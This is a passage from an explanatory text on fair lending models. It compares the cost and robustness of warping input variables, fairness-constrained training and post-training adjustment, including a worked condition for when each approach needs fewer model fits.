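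Constrained models need maintenance for the same reason. If the difference in savings widens, a model that met its limit last year may exceed it this year. The lender can monitor demographic parity from approvals alone, but it needs repayment labels to check equalized odds. Retraining can also require a new search for the penalty strength, because the old value may no longer produce the desired gap. The old value is still a good place to start the search.

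Both approaches perform worse when data errors affect one group more than another. Islam and colleagues introduced errors into the COMPAS records of 50% of Black defendants and 10% of other defendants. Accuracy usually fell by 5 to 10% with both pre-processing and training constraints. Fairness scores mostly stayed within 5% of their earlier values for methods designed to equalize rates of positive predictions, but fell by 8 to 20% for methods designed to equalize error rates.

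Adjusting predictions after training was more robust and usually took less computation. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) describes a LinkedIn method that reorders only the top results of a search, whatever model produced them. It adds a little computation to every search but requires no retraining. A lender mainly concerned about computing time should also consider post-training adjustment.

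### When each approach is cheaper

Suppose a lender needs M models and each constrained model takes R fits. With two groups and k warped variables, warping needs fewer fits when

2k + M < R × M

The credit example warps three variables (k = 3). If a constraint needs 11 fits per model, warping needs fewer fits even for a single model. If an efficient search needs only five, the constraint needs fewer fits for one model, but warping needs fewer for two or more. With 20 warped variables and 11 fits per constrained model, warping needs fewer fits once there are at least five models.

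The time each fit takes can matter more than the number of fits. If a neural network takes three hours to train and the group models are regressions that take seconds, warping adds almost nothing to the three hours. Training the network with 11 penalty strengths takes 33 hours, and 50 rounds of the reductions method take 150. Warping is also likely to take less work when the lender already has a defensible graph or has to use a learning algorithm it cannot modify.

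For a single logistic regression with many features, a constraint will usually take less work overall. Even 50 fits may take only a minute or so, and the lender avoids weeks of work on a graph. A constraint will also usually take less work when a regulator has already specified the measure and tolerance, or when the population changes so often that the lender would have to keep revising the graph and the group models.
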